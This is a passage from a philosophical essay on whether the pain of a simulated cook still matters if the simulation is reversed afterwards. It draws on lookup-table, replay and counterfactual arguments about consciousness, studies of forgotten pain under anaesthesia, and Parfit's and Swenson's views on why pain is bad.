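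The table seems not to feel anything because using it only involves finding an entry and playing it. Someone had to work out the entries first, though, and several people who replied to Dai thought that any suffering would have happened then. The engineer could fill in the ten-entry table by running the original module once at each level of damage. Nine of those ten runs would be painful if the lowest level means no damage, and the table could then replace the module in thousands of later burns. Filling in the larger table the same way would take at least 10⁵⁰ runs to replace the module in a single burn.

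It is also hard to say what counts as a lookup table. In a discussion of brain emulation on LessWrong, one participant imagined a table that gives the result of torturing a whole brain, then separate tables for its main regions, small groups of neurons and single neurons, and finally a four-row table for one logical operation. An ordinary computer chip does what this last table describes at every step. A functionalist who thinks the simulated cook can suffer therefore can't object to tables as such. The participant guessed that looking up the whole brain causes no new experience, and that looking up neurons one at a time probably causes some. If that is right, whether a lookup causes new experience depends on how much of the original process each entry skips.

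### Replays and skipped steps

That discussion began with a puzzle about a man called John Smith. Torturing him is wrong even if the torturers then restore his body and mind to their earlier state, and torturing a detailed simulation of him seems no better. In the next version, the computer saves each step of the simulation to disk and later loads the steps back into memory, one after another, without calculating anything. Then it encrypts the saved steps, and someone loses the key. Finally, it encrypts them with a random key as long as the data, which makes them indistinguishable from random numbers. Writing random numbers into a computer's memory can't be wrong, so the wrongness must disappear at some point, but the puzzle's author couldn't find a convincing one.

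Many respondents place the change at the point where the simulation becomes a replay. In a simulation, each state produces the next, so changing one state changes those that follow, but in a replay the computer loads the next saved state even if the operator has changed the current one.

The puzzle's author answered with the example of a computer that randomly chooses at each step whether to calculate the next state or read it from the disk. The cook's states are the same either way, and nobody watching from outside could tell which steps the computer had calculated. Someone who thinks that replays don't hurt has to say that the cook's suffering depends on these random choices. That is uncomfortable but not absurd, because calculating a number and copying it are different physical events even if they give the same number.

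Replacing the burn module with a replay has a more practical problem, because the replay gives the right message only for the recorded burn. If the cook touches a cooler pan, it still sends the message for the hot one.

A shortcut can respond to any pan and still leave out most of the process. Suppose a number doubles every second for ten seconds. A machine can double it ten times, or multiply it once by 1,024 and never produce the numbers in between. Aguirre's djinn, tired of simulating its victim moment by moment, finds a shortcut like this for a quantum system. It rewrites the victim's state as a sum of states that each have a definite energy:

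ψ(t) = Σ cₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ) |Eₙ⟩

Here cₙ is the amount of each energy state at the start, Eₙ is its energy, t is the time and ħ is a constant. Each term only rotates at its own steady rate, so the djinn can calculate the victim's state at any t without going through the earlier states.

The djinn then wonders how many moments it needs to calculate. If it calculates a tenth of them, does the victim suffer a tenth as much? Perhaps one is enough, if at that moment the victim remembers suffering. And because finding the energy states only changes how the djinn describes the system, the suffering might already exist once the djinn has chosen the starting state and the laws, before it calculates anything. But then the djinn could also create enormous happiness just by imagining a slightly different starting state, and Aguirre leaves the djinn perplexed.

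If the engineer used a shortcut for the whole cook, it could produce her state five seconds after the burn, and she would remember pain that no machine had simulated. Her memory would be worse evidence of pain than her note in Deutsch's experiment, although nothing in her present state would reveal the difference. Such shortcuts may be rare, however. The djinn's requires a calculation too large for anyone but a djinn, and nobody knows how to reach the final state of most complicated programs without going through the steps.

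### Does it matter what would have happened otherwise?

A replay and a simulation can go through the same states, but they would respond differently to a different burn. Philosophers disagree about whether facts about what would have happened, called counterfactuals, can affect what someone feels now. The same issue came up with the backward run, because Finney's reason for discounting it depended on a disturbance that never happened.

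Computationalists, who think that running the right computation is enough for experience, have a good reason to say that counterfactuals matter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that anyone can match the changing positions of a rock's atoms to the steps of any program. If someone labels one moment "touches the pan", the next "pain of 5" and the next "lets go", the rock has apparently run the simulation of the cook's burn. The natural reply is that a real computation must also respond correctly to other inputs. The simulated cook would have held on to a cold pan, but the rock doesn't respond to pans at all.

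Mark Bishop rejected this reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) and again in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009). He starts with a robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious, and fixes everything its sensors will receive for a few minutes. The program contains many tests of the form "if the damage is zero, carry on; otherwise, let go", but with fixed inputs the robot takes only one option each time. Bishop replaces the tests one by one with a plain instruction to do what the robot was going to do anyway. At the end, the robot goes through a fixed sequence, and a digital counter can go through the same sequence if someone labels its states to match. So either the counter feels whatever the robot felt, or the robot's experience changed when Bishop removed options it was never going to take.

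He rules out the second possibility with the philosopher Tim Maudlin's principle that two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity have the same experience. In a 2006 talk called *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Ron Chrisley objected that the activity isn't the same, because the original robot carries out each test and the altered one doesn't.

Bishop answers with an argument about compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. A good compiler deletes any test whose result it can predict, such as whether 11 is greater than 10. Bishop finds it absurd that a robot's experience should depend on the choice of compiler. He imagines four robots, each looking at a red card. One works normally, one has a red lamp shining permanently on its sensor, one has a sensor stuck on "red", and one has a memory cell stuck at the value for red. All four run the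 same program, so he thinks they must have the same experience. Yet a compiler could delete the last robot's test for colour, because its result never changes.

This does not fully answer Chrisley. Until the compiler deletes the test, all four robots could still respond to another colour if its value reached their program. Deleting the test changes the program that runs, and anyone who thinks experience depends on the program should expect such changes to matter sometimes. Deleting one test may not matter much, but Bishop's argument requires deleting all of them, which leaves a program that doesn't respond to anything.

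Maudlin's own example avoids this difficulty by adding machinery instead of removing it. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) explains that he compared Klara, a machine that carries out a conscious computation, with Olympia, which goes through the same states by reading them from a recording. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious, and it can't handle different inputs. Maudlin fixes the second problem by connecting it to copies of Klara that would take over if the input changed but do nothing on the actual input. If counterfactuals matter, connecting and disconnecting these idle copies switches consciousness on and off.

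Colin Klein objected that Olympia is a special case of an oracle machine, which gets answers from a source outside the computation. He doubts that consciousness could depend on this kind of computation. His objection works well against a bare recording, but it applies less clearly to Olympia with the copies attached, since the copies can compute everything themselves.

### A replay that does nothing

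Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) raise the same problem with neurons in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*. They imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. The experimenters then force each neuron to fire exactly as before, and her finger presses the button again. If the firing is enough for her to see green, she sees it this time too. But the neurons no longer need to affect one another, so the experimenters could block every connection between them, cut out her visual cortex and eventually scatter the neurons across the world. She would still see green as long as each neuron fired on time.

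Most people will say that she stops seeing green somewhere in this series, and a natural explanation is that seeing green requires neurons to cause one another to fire. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) therefore designed a replay that preserves these causal links. They simulated a network of five neurons, all of which fired in response to green light, while only one fired in response to red or blue. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then attached a device to each neuron that compares its voltage with the recording and injects current only when the two differ.

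| Light | Device | Current injected | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five |
| Red | Off | None | One |
| Red | On | Enough to replace the missing input | All five |
| Green | On | None | All five |

In the first and last rows, the neurons do exactly the same things, and the causes are the same. But with the device on, the network can no longer respond to red, so its computation is reduced to one fixed sequence. Gidon and colleagues conclude that a functionalist must say the experience has changed, or even disappeared, although the device has done nothing.

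Suppose the engineer uses this device on a human cook. It holds a recording of a burn, and she then happens to get exactly the same burn again. She screams, and every neuron fires as it would have without the device. If losing the alternatives removes her pain, the device has removed all of it without ever intervening, and she will never know.

The simulation shows only that the device would inject no current. Five neurons aren't conscious, and Gidon and colleagues use them as a stand-in for whatever computation the reader thinks is conscious. The rest of their case is an argument about what functionalists have to accept, and there are several replies to it.

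One is that the device belongs to the system, because a neuron with the device attached fires on schedule whatever its neighbours do, which makes it a different component. Gidon and colleagues accept that a functionalist should count the device this way, and that functionalists can ignore some lost alternatives. For example, if the woman wore glasses that turned all light green, no other colour would reach her brain, but the computation behind her experience of green would be intact. The functionalist's claim therefore covers only alternatives inside the process. This limit makes the claim less strange, but it doesn't explain why she can't feel the change.

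Kanai and Ma (2026) offer a more detailed computationalist reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. In earlier work, they treated two states of a system as the same if both would lead to the same outputs after every possible series of later inputs. By that standard, a complete lookup table is equivalent to the process it replaces. They now think the standard leaves out something that is probably important for consciousness, and that a proper comparison must also change the systems' inner parts and see how the other parts respond. In the original burn module, lowering the pain partway through the process weakens the message. A table that goes straight from damage to message has no intermediate value to lower, and in a replay, changing one saved state has no effect on the next.

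This gives computationalists a principled way to exclude tables and replays. But Kanai and Ma's main result is conditional. If experience depends on a system's inner causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation, including a simulation, has the same experience. Someone who agrees with Maudlin will reject the condition, because they think experience should depend on what a brain is doing and not on what it would do if someone interfered. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. If so, they change what the brain does, so they are not an example of a drug that removes experience by removing unused alternatives.

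The forum post *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity* considers what each choice implies about torture. If counterfactuals don't matter, a wall might be undergoing torture, because someone could label its atoms as the rock's were labelled. If they do matter, removing neurons that weren't going to fire might end the victim's experience during the torture. The writer finds both conclusions hard to accept and doesn't settle on either.

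### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a kind of replacement that keeps much more than the output. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the sting of a burn.) His argument concerns systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists a system's components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. For a brain, he mostly takes the components to be neurons.

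Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so the man's behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon version feels nothing, the man's experience must either vanish at one replacement or fade over many. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing a single neuron could remove all of the man's experience. So he considers Joe, who is halfway through the series and whose experience has faded. Joe is at a noisy basketball game with what he calls a throbbing headache, but he feels only a slight twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the experience wouldn't fade and that the silicon version would feel what the man felt, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

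The argument doesn't cover replacing the whole burn module with a lookup table. If the module contains a thousand neurons, replacing each one with a chip keeps all the connections between them. The table keeps only the module's connection to the rest of the cook, and it has no parts that influence one another as the neurons did.

Someone could still extend the argument to the table by assuming that a rational, attentive person can't be wrong about her own pain. The cook is as rational as Joe, and she says that her finger is burning, so on that assumption the swap makes no difference to what she feels. But she couldn't detect any change to the module's interior that left its message the same, so by the same reasoning none of her pain was ever in the interior. This is consistent with global workspace theory, on which her pain begins when the message arrives.

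Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, gives a reason to resist this argument while answering a related one, in which a switch changes a person's experience back and forth without the person noticing. He thinks introspection could well miss a real difference in experience if the replaced part sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain. The burn module is a clear case, because the cook knows about it only through the message it sends.

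Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects to the argument about chips itself and suggests that Joe's headache never fades to a twinge. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain and has to occur in living tissue. The pattern stays the same throughout the surgery, but it gradually becomes unclear whether the thing in Joe's skull still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether he has the throbbing headache, but he definitely doesn't have a milder one, so he isn't mistaking a faint experience for a vivid one. This objection assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that it involves the brain as a whole, and Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. It also makes it hard to decide how to help Joe, because there may be no fact about whether he needs a painkiller.

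### What each side has to add

The cook's behaviour doesn't show whether a substitute hurts. The claim that every substitute with the same outputs hurts as much as the original requires a further premise, that experience depends only on which outputs follow which inputs. Anyone who says a substitute might not hurt has to assume that experience depends on something else about the process, and people who share this assumption disagree about what else matters. The table applies each premise to a burn in a human brain and to substitutes that run on silicon.

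| What experience depends on | A chip for each neuron | A complete lookup table | A replay of recorded states | A shortcut that works for any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outputs follow which inputs | Hurts | Hurts | May not hurt, since it is right for only one burn | Hurts |
| The series of states that actually occurs | Hurts | Doesn't hurt | Hurts | Doesn't hurt, or hurts less |
| How the inner parts affect one another, including how they would respond to changes | Hurts | Doesn't hurt | Doesn't hurt | Doesn't hurt if it leaves out those parts |
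| Activity in living brain tissue | Doesn't hurt | Doesn't hurt | Doesn't hurt | Doesn't hurt |

Chalmers needs the third premise, as do Kanai and Ma, while Maudlin's principle supports the second over the third. Premise 2 of the argument for undoing a pain concerns only what a pain does to the rest of the mind, so it can't be used to choose between them.

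## Does a pain that leaves no trace still count?

Some hospital patients seem to feel pain that they later can't remember. These are the closest real cases to untorture, since nobody can run a person backwards. Doctors already have to decide how much such pain matters.

### Pain under anaesthesia

For many operations, the anaesthetist gives a muscle relaxant as well as anaesthetic drugs that should make the patient unconscious. If the anaesthetic drugs fail, the patient is awake but paralysed and can't tell anyone. In the 1970s Michael Tunstall found a way to check, called the isolated forearm technique. A tight cuff on one arm keeps the relaxant out of the hand, so the hand can still move. Researchers ask the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze again if they are in pain.

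Sanders and colleagues, in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), tested 260 adults under general anaesthesia just after a breathing tube was put into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6 per cent) squeezed on command, and five of the twelve signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Because responders tended to be younger, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test on 338 people aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022). Thirty-seven (11 per cent) responded. About half of them signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery. If the signals did indicate pain, about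 one young adult in twenty was in pain just after intubation and later forgot it.

Other studies have found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients, or 35 per cent, responded. But most of the studies were of low quality and many used light anaesthesia, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary operations.

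A squeeze may not show that the patient feels anything. Lennertz and colleagues also read nonsense statements to their patients. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four responded only to the nonsense, so some of the squeezes were probably accidental. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, notes that patients in these studies obey commands but rarely move their free hand to get help. In contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who haven't had a relaxant may move when the surgeon cuts, but none of the 300 patients in two trials moved on command. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain detects that an intended movement hasn't happened. He doesn't treat a squeeze as proof of consciousness.

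His caution is reasonable, but it applies less easily to the second squeeze, because a patient has to understand a question about pain to answer it. *Making brain monitoring routine* treats these responses as voluntary but leaves open what the patients experience.

Pain from propofol is easier to interpret. This common anaesthetic often burns as it enters the vein, while the patient is still awake. Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, observed 1,043 patients at a Belgian hospital and interviewed them the next day. During the injection, 676 of them (65 per cent) grimaced, complained, pulled their hand away or reacted otherwise. Only 102 remembered any pain, which they typically rated at 7 out of 10. The reactions hardly predicted who would remember pain, since 68 per cent of those who remembered it had reacted,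 compared with 65 per cent of the others.

Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many reactions were reflexes in people who were about to lose consciousness. That may be true of people who pulled their hand away. But 130 patients complained aloud, and 116 of those didn't remember any pain the next day. It is hard to believe that all these complaints were reflexes, so some patients probably felt pain they soon forgot.

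Bellouni and colleagues also think the memory of pain may matter more to patients than the pain itself, and ask whether doctors should concentrate on preventing pain in those likely to remember it. They are concerned with patients' satisfaction and fear of future operations, and they still accept that doctors should generally avoid causing pain. But if a pain is bad when someone feels it, the 116 patients who complained of pain and later forgot it have as strong a claim to relief as anyone who remembers.

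### What forgetting leaves behind

Some drugs seem to prevent the memory of a pain without preventing much of the pain. Midazolam, a common sedative, stops people from forming new memories. In 24 healthy volunteers, it didn't significantly reduce pain from contact heat compared with a placebo. *Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear* (2021) reports that 26 healthy adults who did a memory task with periodic pain remembered less after midazolam than after either salt water or ketamine.

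In 1993 Ian Russell used the isolated forearm technique during major gynaecological surgery under midazolam and an opioid. Linassi and colleagues report that 23 of the 32 patients responded, but only three later remembered the surgery.

Even when patients forget, the pain and the surgery leave other traces. The patients still have a wound, and their bodies may have reacted to the pain. Sanders and colleagues found signs of a stress response in half of the patients who squeezed but in only 2.4 per cent of the rest. Patients may also learn something they can't consciously recall. In a case from 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with severe amnesia when she shook it. She soon forgot the incident but was then reluctant to shake his hand, and couldn't properly explain why.

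*General Anesthesia* accepts that patients may form unconscious memories during surgery. But these memories wouldn't prove that the patient had felt pain. As *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* explains, they show only that information from the operation influenced what the patient did later.

A whole-system reversal would remove the wound, the stress response and any unconscious memory. So someone who thinks a forgotten operation was bad for the patient may be thinking partly of effects that untorture would undo.

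### Dennett's amnestic

Dennett imagines a purer case of forgetting in "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain". He recalls that in the 1940s some doctors operated on patients using only curare, a paralysing drug that they mistook for an anaesthetic. The patients lay still, then complained afterwards of terrible pain. Most were infants or small children, and the doctors didn't believe them. Pandit mentions a 1947 report on a volunteer who was completely paralysed while awake and described choking and breathlessness.

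Dennett then imagines adding an amnestic, a drug that does nothing for a few hours and then erases all memory of those hours. A patient who receives both drugs feels every cut, can't move, and wakes up with no complaint. The patient can't tell from memory whether they had a real anaesthetic. Their stillness during surgery and silence afterwards aren't evidence that they felt nothing.

Research on mice suggests that a drug's effects on memory and on consciousness can be at least partly separate. Etomidate, another anaesthetic, normally sedates mice and impairs their memory. Mice without one type of receptor were sedated as much as ordinary mice when given the drug, but kept their memory. Nothing in principle seems to rule out the opposite case, a drug that removes only memory.

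Suppose a hospital offers you either an ordinary anaesthetic or Dennett's mixture, and guarantees that your body will recover equally well with both. Most people would choose the anaesthetic, and would probably pay a good deal extra for it. They would be paying to avoid a pain they would never remember, so they don't seem to think that forgetting a pain removes what is bad about it.

### Parfit's hospital

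The choice looks different once the operation is over. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes the case "My Past or Future Operations". You are in hospital for a safe but very painful operation. You can't have an anaesthetic because you have to cooperate with the surgeon, so the hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the operation. You wake up and don't know whether you have had yours yet. You are either the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today, and the nurse can't remember which.

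Parfit would much rather be the first patient, and most people agree. They prefer ten hours of agony that is over to one hour still to come. But if you had been asked two days earlier, you would have chosen the one-hour operation, even though you knew you would forget either one. Neither operation has become more or less painful since then. Your preference changed because the ten-hour operation is now in your past. The preference is therefore poor evidence that a forgotten pain no longer counts, though a defender of premise 4 might cite it.

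Forgetting doesn't cause the relief, either. Even if you remembered yesterday's ten hours perfectly, you would still be glad not to face another hour today. The drug is in the story mainly to make you unsure which patient you are.

Parfit also considers other people's pain. Suppose you are far from home and learn that your mother is dying and will suffer for months. Then you learn that the news was out of date, and she has already suffered those months and died. Parfit doesn't think this should come as a great relief. When the pain is someone else's, people seem to care much less about whether it is past or future. For the operator of a simulation, the cook's pain is someone else's. So even if the cook would be relieved to learn that her torture was over, this doesn't show that the operator may disregard the torture.

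### Bad when someone feels it

Most people would explain the choice of a real anaesthetic by saying that pain is bad while someone feels it, whatever happens later. In *Pain and Value*, Swenson (2006) sorts the usual theories of why pain is bad into four groups:

- **Dislike theories:** Pain is bad because the person dislikes it.
- **Mental state theories:** Pain is bad because it is unpleasant.
- **Motivation theories:** Pain is bad because it involves an urge to get away.
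- **Representation theories:** Pain is bad because it represents damage to the body.

All four can be true of the cook while her finger hurts. If they are, reversing the simulation afterwards can't change the fact that she disliked the pain or wanted to get away from it.

Swenson thinks each theory identifies only part of what is bad about pain. He treats a pain as a sensation together with a reaction to it, which may include fear, beliefs and desires. A headache is worse for someone who knows cancer is causing it, even if the sensation is the same. He also thinks many pains are bad because they take away a person's control over their mind and body. He imagines someone threatening to kill your child if you take your hand out of a pot of water before it boils. As the water heats up, your hand seems to be pulling itself out, and you begin to find excuses for letting it.

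Swenson quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore's test for whether something is good in itself, which is to ask whether it would still be good if nothing else existed. The same test works for badness, and it suits the puzzle about untorture. A perfectly reversed hour of agony has no lasting effects inside the simulation, so it comes close to a pain in isolation. If a universe containing only that hour would be bad, the hour's badness doesn't depend on what comes after it.

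Swenson thinks pain is bad partly because of how it relates to other goods, such as autonomy, so he can't rely on Moore's test alone. But on his view, untorture still harms the cook, because she loses control of her thoughts during the hour, even if she later regains it.

### Frustrated preferences

On another view, pain is bad because people don't want to be in it. One participant in the 2011 LessWrong discussion of Wei Dai's experiment held this view and saw nothing wrong with inflicting pain on a masochist or a volunteer. The view also explains why people object to Dennett's mixture, since they don't want the pain it would fail to prevent.

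Whether reversal helps depends on when someone must have a wish for it to count. At noon the cook desperately wants the burning to stop, and it doesn't. If having the wish at noon is enough, the reversal comes too late to remove the harm. If only the wishes she still has at the end count, the operator can remove the harm by removing the wish. But then a torturer could remove the harm of torture with a drug that made the victim glad of it, which is hard to accept.

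Even the second version doesn't make untorture harmless. People usually have a standing wish never to suffer torture, including torture they will forget. If the cook has this wish before the hour begins, she also has it after the reversal, because the operator has restored her earlier state exactly. The torture frustrated her wish, though she doesn't know it. To reach zero, a defender of premise 4 would have to say that frustrated wishes count only if the person finds out about them, which would also mean that a betrayal you never discover does you no harm.

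### Damage and disruption

Another participant in the same discussion defended a view on which untorture might succeed. They argued that the sensation of pain isn't bad in itself and that what matters is damage, because it stops people from doing things they could otherwise have done. On this view, pain signals harm the way a smoke alarm signals fire. They added that pain can also restrain people, since someone in agony can't do much else, and that hurting people encourages others to settle arguments with violence. A second participant largely agreed, and thought that the worst effects of a pain are on what you do later. For example, you might flinch from the person who hurt you when you would have preferred to trust them.

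Pandit describes evidence that lasting harm doesn't always match the amount of pain. In a large British audit of patients who woke during surgery, only those who had received a muscle relaxant developed psychological trauma, and being unable to move distressed them more than any pain did.

If damage is all that matters, a complete reversal removes everything bad about the torture. The cook's finger is unhurt, and she doesn't flinch from anyone. The defender of the view accepted this kind of result, saying that a period of pain, however intense, wouldn't seem very important if they could be sure of being completely undamaged afterwards.

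A critic objected that six hours of torture without lasting damage would then be no worse than six hours in a room with nothing to do. The defender might reply that torture always causes lasting psychological damage, so the critic added a second case in which the torturer kills the victim after six hours. The victim doesn't live long enough to suffer lasting damage, so on the defender's view the torture should be no worse than killing the person at once.

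The defender admitted that this gave them pause. They replied that torture is more than severe pain, and described a doctor who lobotomised a woman while asking her simple questions to see how well she could still answer. They found this as repulsive as torture, even if she felt no pain and died soon afterwards, because the doctor had complete power over her and used her idly. They then considered a man who is tricked into holding his hand in a painful device for half an hour before his execution. They accepted that this was no worse than executing him at once, although they weren't entirely happy about it.

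The critic answered that the lobotomy shows only that things other than pain can be bad. That seems right, and an example without a torturer makes a stronger case against the damage view. Suppose a rockfall traps two climbers and both die six hours later. One is unconscious throughout, while the other is in agony. Neither has any future for the pain to damage, and nobody has used either of them. If you could get morphine to one climber, you would give it to the one in agony, and the damage view doesn't explain why.

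The second participant answered the critic differently, suggesting that torture before death is worse than a quick death because it gives the victim time to realise that all their plans have come to nothing. The critic pointed out that six comfortable hours would leave the victim more able to dwell on this, so by that reasoning they should be worse than torture. The participant replied that someone in comfort can choose to think about other things, while someone under torture has to attend to the pain.

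This is a better answer, but it changes the view. The harm is now the victim's loss of freedom during the six hours, which is very close to what Swenson says about control. That loss doesn't have to leave any damage, so the operator can't remove it by restoring the cook's earlier state. Someone who wants reversal to cancel the whole harm has to count only lasting damage as harm, which brings back the problem of the climbers.

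### End states and histories

Premise 4 works best with a theory that judges an hour only by how things stand at the end. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states that the cook and her kitchen go through. On an end-state theory, the value of the hour depends only on the last one:

V = F(sₙ)

A history-based theory also takes account of the earlier states. The simplest version adds up the value of what happens in each:

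V = v(s₀) + v(s₁) + … + v(sₙ)

Suppose the cook's burn involves 10 units of suffering and leaves her nervous around the stove, which adds 3 units of harm. For simplicity, assume she experiences nothing while the machine runs backwards. In the last row, she enjoys a party instead of being burned.

| What the operator does | The cook at the end | End-state value | History-based value |
|---|---|---|---|
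| Leaves the machine off | As before | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the burn | Nervous | −3 | −13 |
| Runs the burn, then reverses everything | As before | 0 | −10 |
| Runs a party, then reverses everything | As before | 0 | +10 |

On both theories, reversing the burn improves matters by 3 units, because it removes the cook's nervousness. The theories differ on the other 10 units, which are for the suffering itself. On the end-state theory, the total after reversal is zero because those 10 units never counted, even when the operator didn't reverse anything. The theory therefore gives the operator no reason to think that reversal cancelled the suffering.

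A defender of an end-state theory also has to specify when the end is. If it is the end of the cook's life, the end state is the same whether her life was happy or miserable, because she is dead either way. If it is the end of the hour, the verdict on a torture that stops at one o'clock will be very different from the verdict at half past twelve, when it is still going on. The defender could avoid choosing a time by judging every moment and combining the results, but then the theory would be history-based.

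The cook can have been in agony even though her final state is exactly the same as her first, just as a swimmer who crosses a pool and comes back has swum two lengths. The first, third and last rows of the table all end in that state, so the operator can't use it to tell whether she was switched off, in agony or at a party. A defender of premise 4 might reply that nothing bad happened because the two states are the same, but that reasoning would also prove that there had been no party.

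A program run on an ordinary computer usually leaves other evidence. The operator remembers starting it, and the electricity meter shows that the machine was running. Someone could imagine reversing the memory and the meter reading too, and could agree with Aaronson that there may be no fact about suffering if the laws of physics rule out any record of it. That is a claim about what makes statements about the past true, and comparing the cook's first and last states doesn't support it. The claim is also hard to apply when the operator copies out a result before reversing the machine, because the result is a record that something ran.

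### The episode and the person

Even if premise 4 were true and the hour added up to zero, it wouldn't follow that the cook doesn't matter or that the operator may do as they like with her. She might have refused to take part. The power might fail before the operator finished, leaving her with the pain and the memory of it. And the operator would still be using her in the way the defender of the damage view found repulsive in the lobotomy story. A being with moral status can have these complaints whatever the total for one hour.

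The operator also can't learn whether the cook has moral status by undoing one of her pains, because a reversible machine can return to an earlier state whether or not it can be hurt. A reversible calculator, for example, can add two numbers and then subtract one of them to return to its earlier state.
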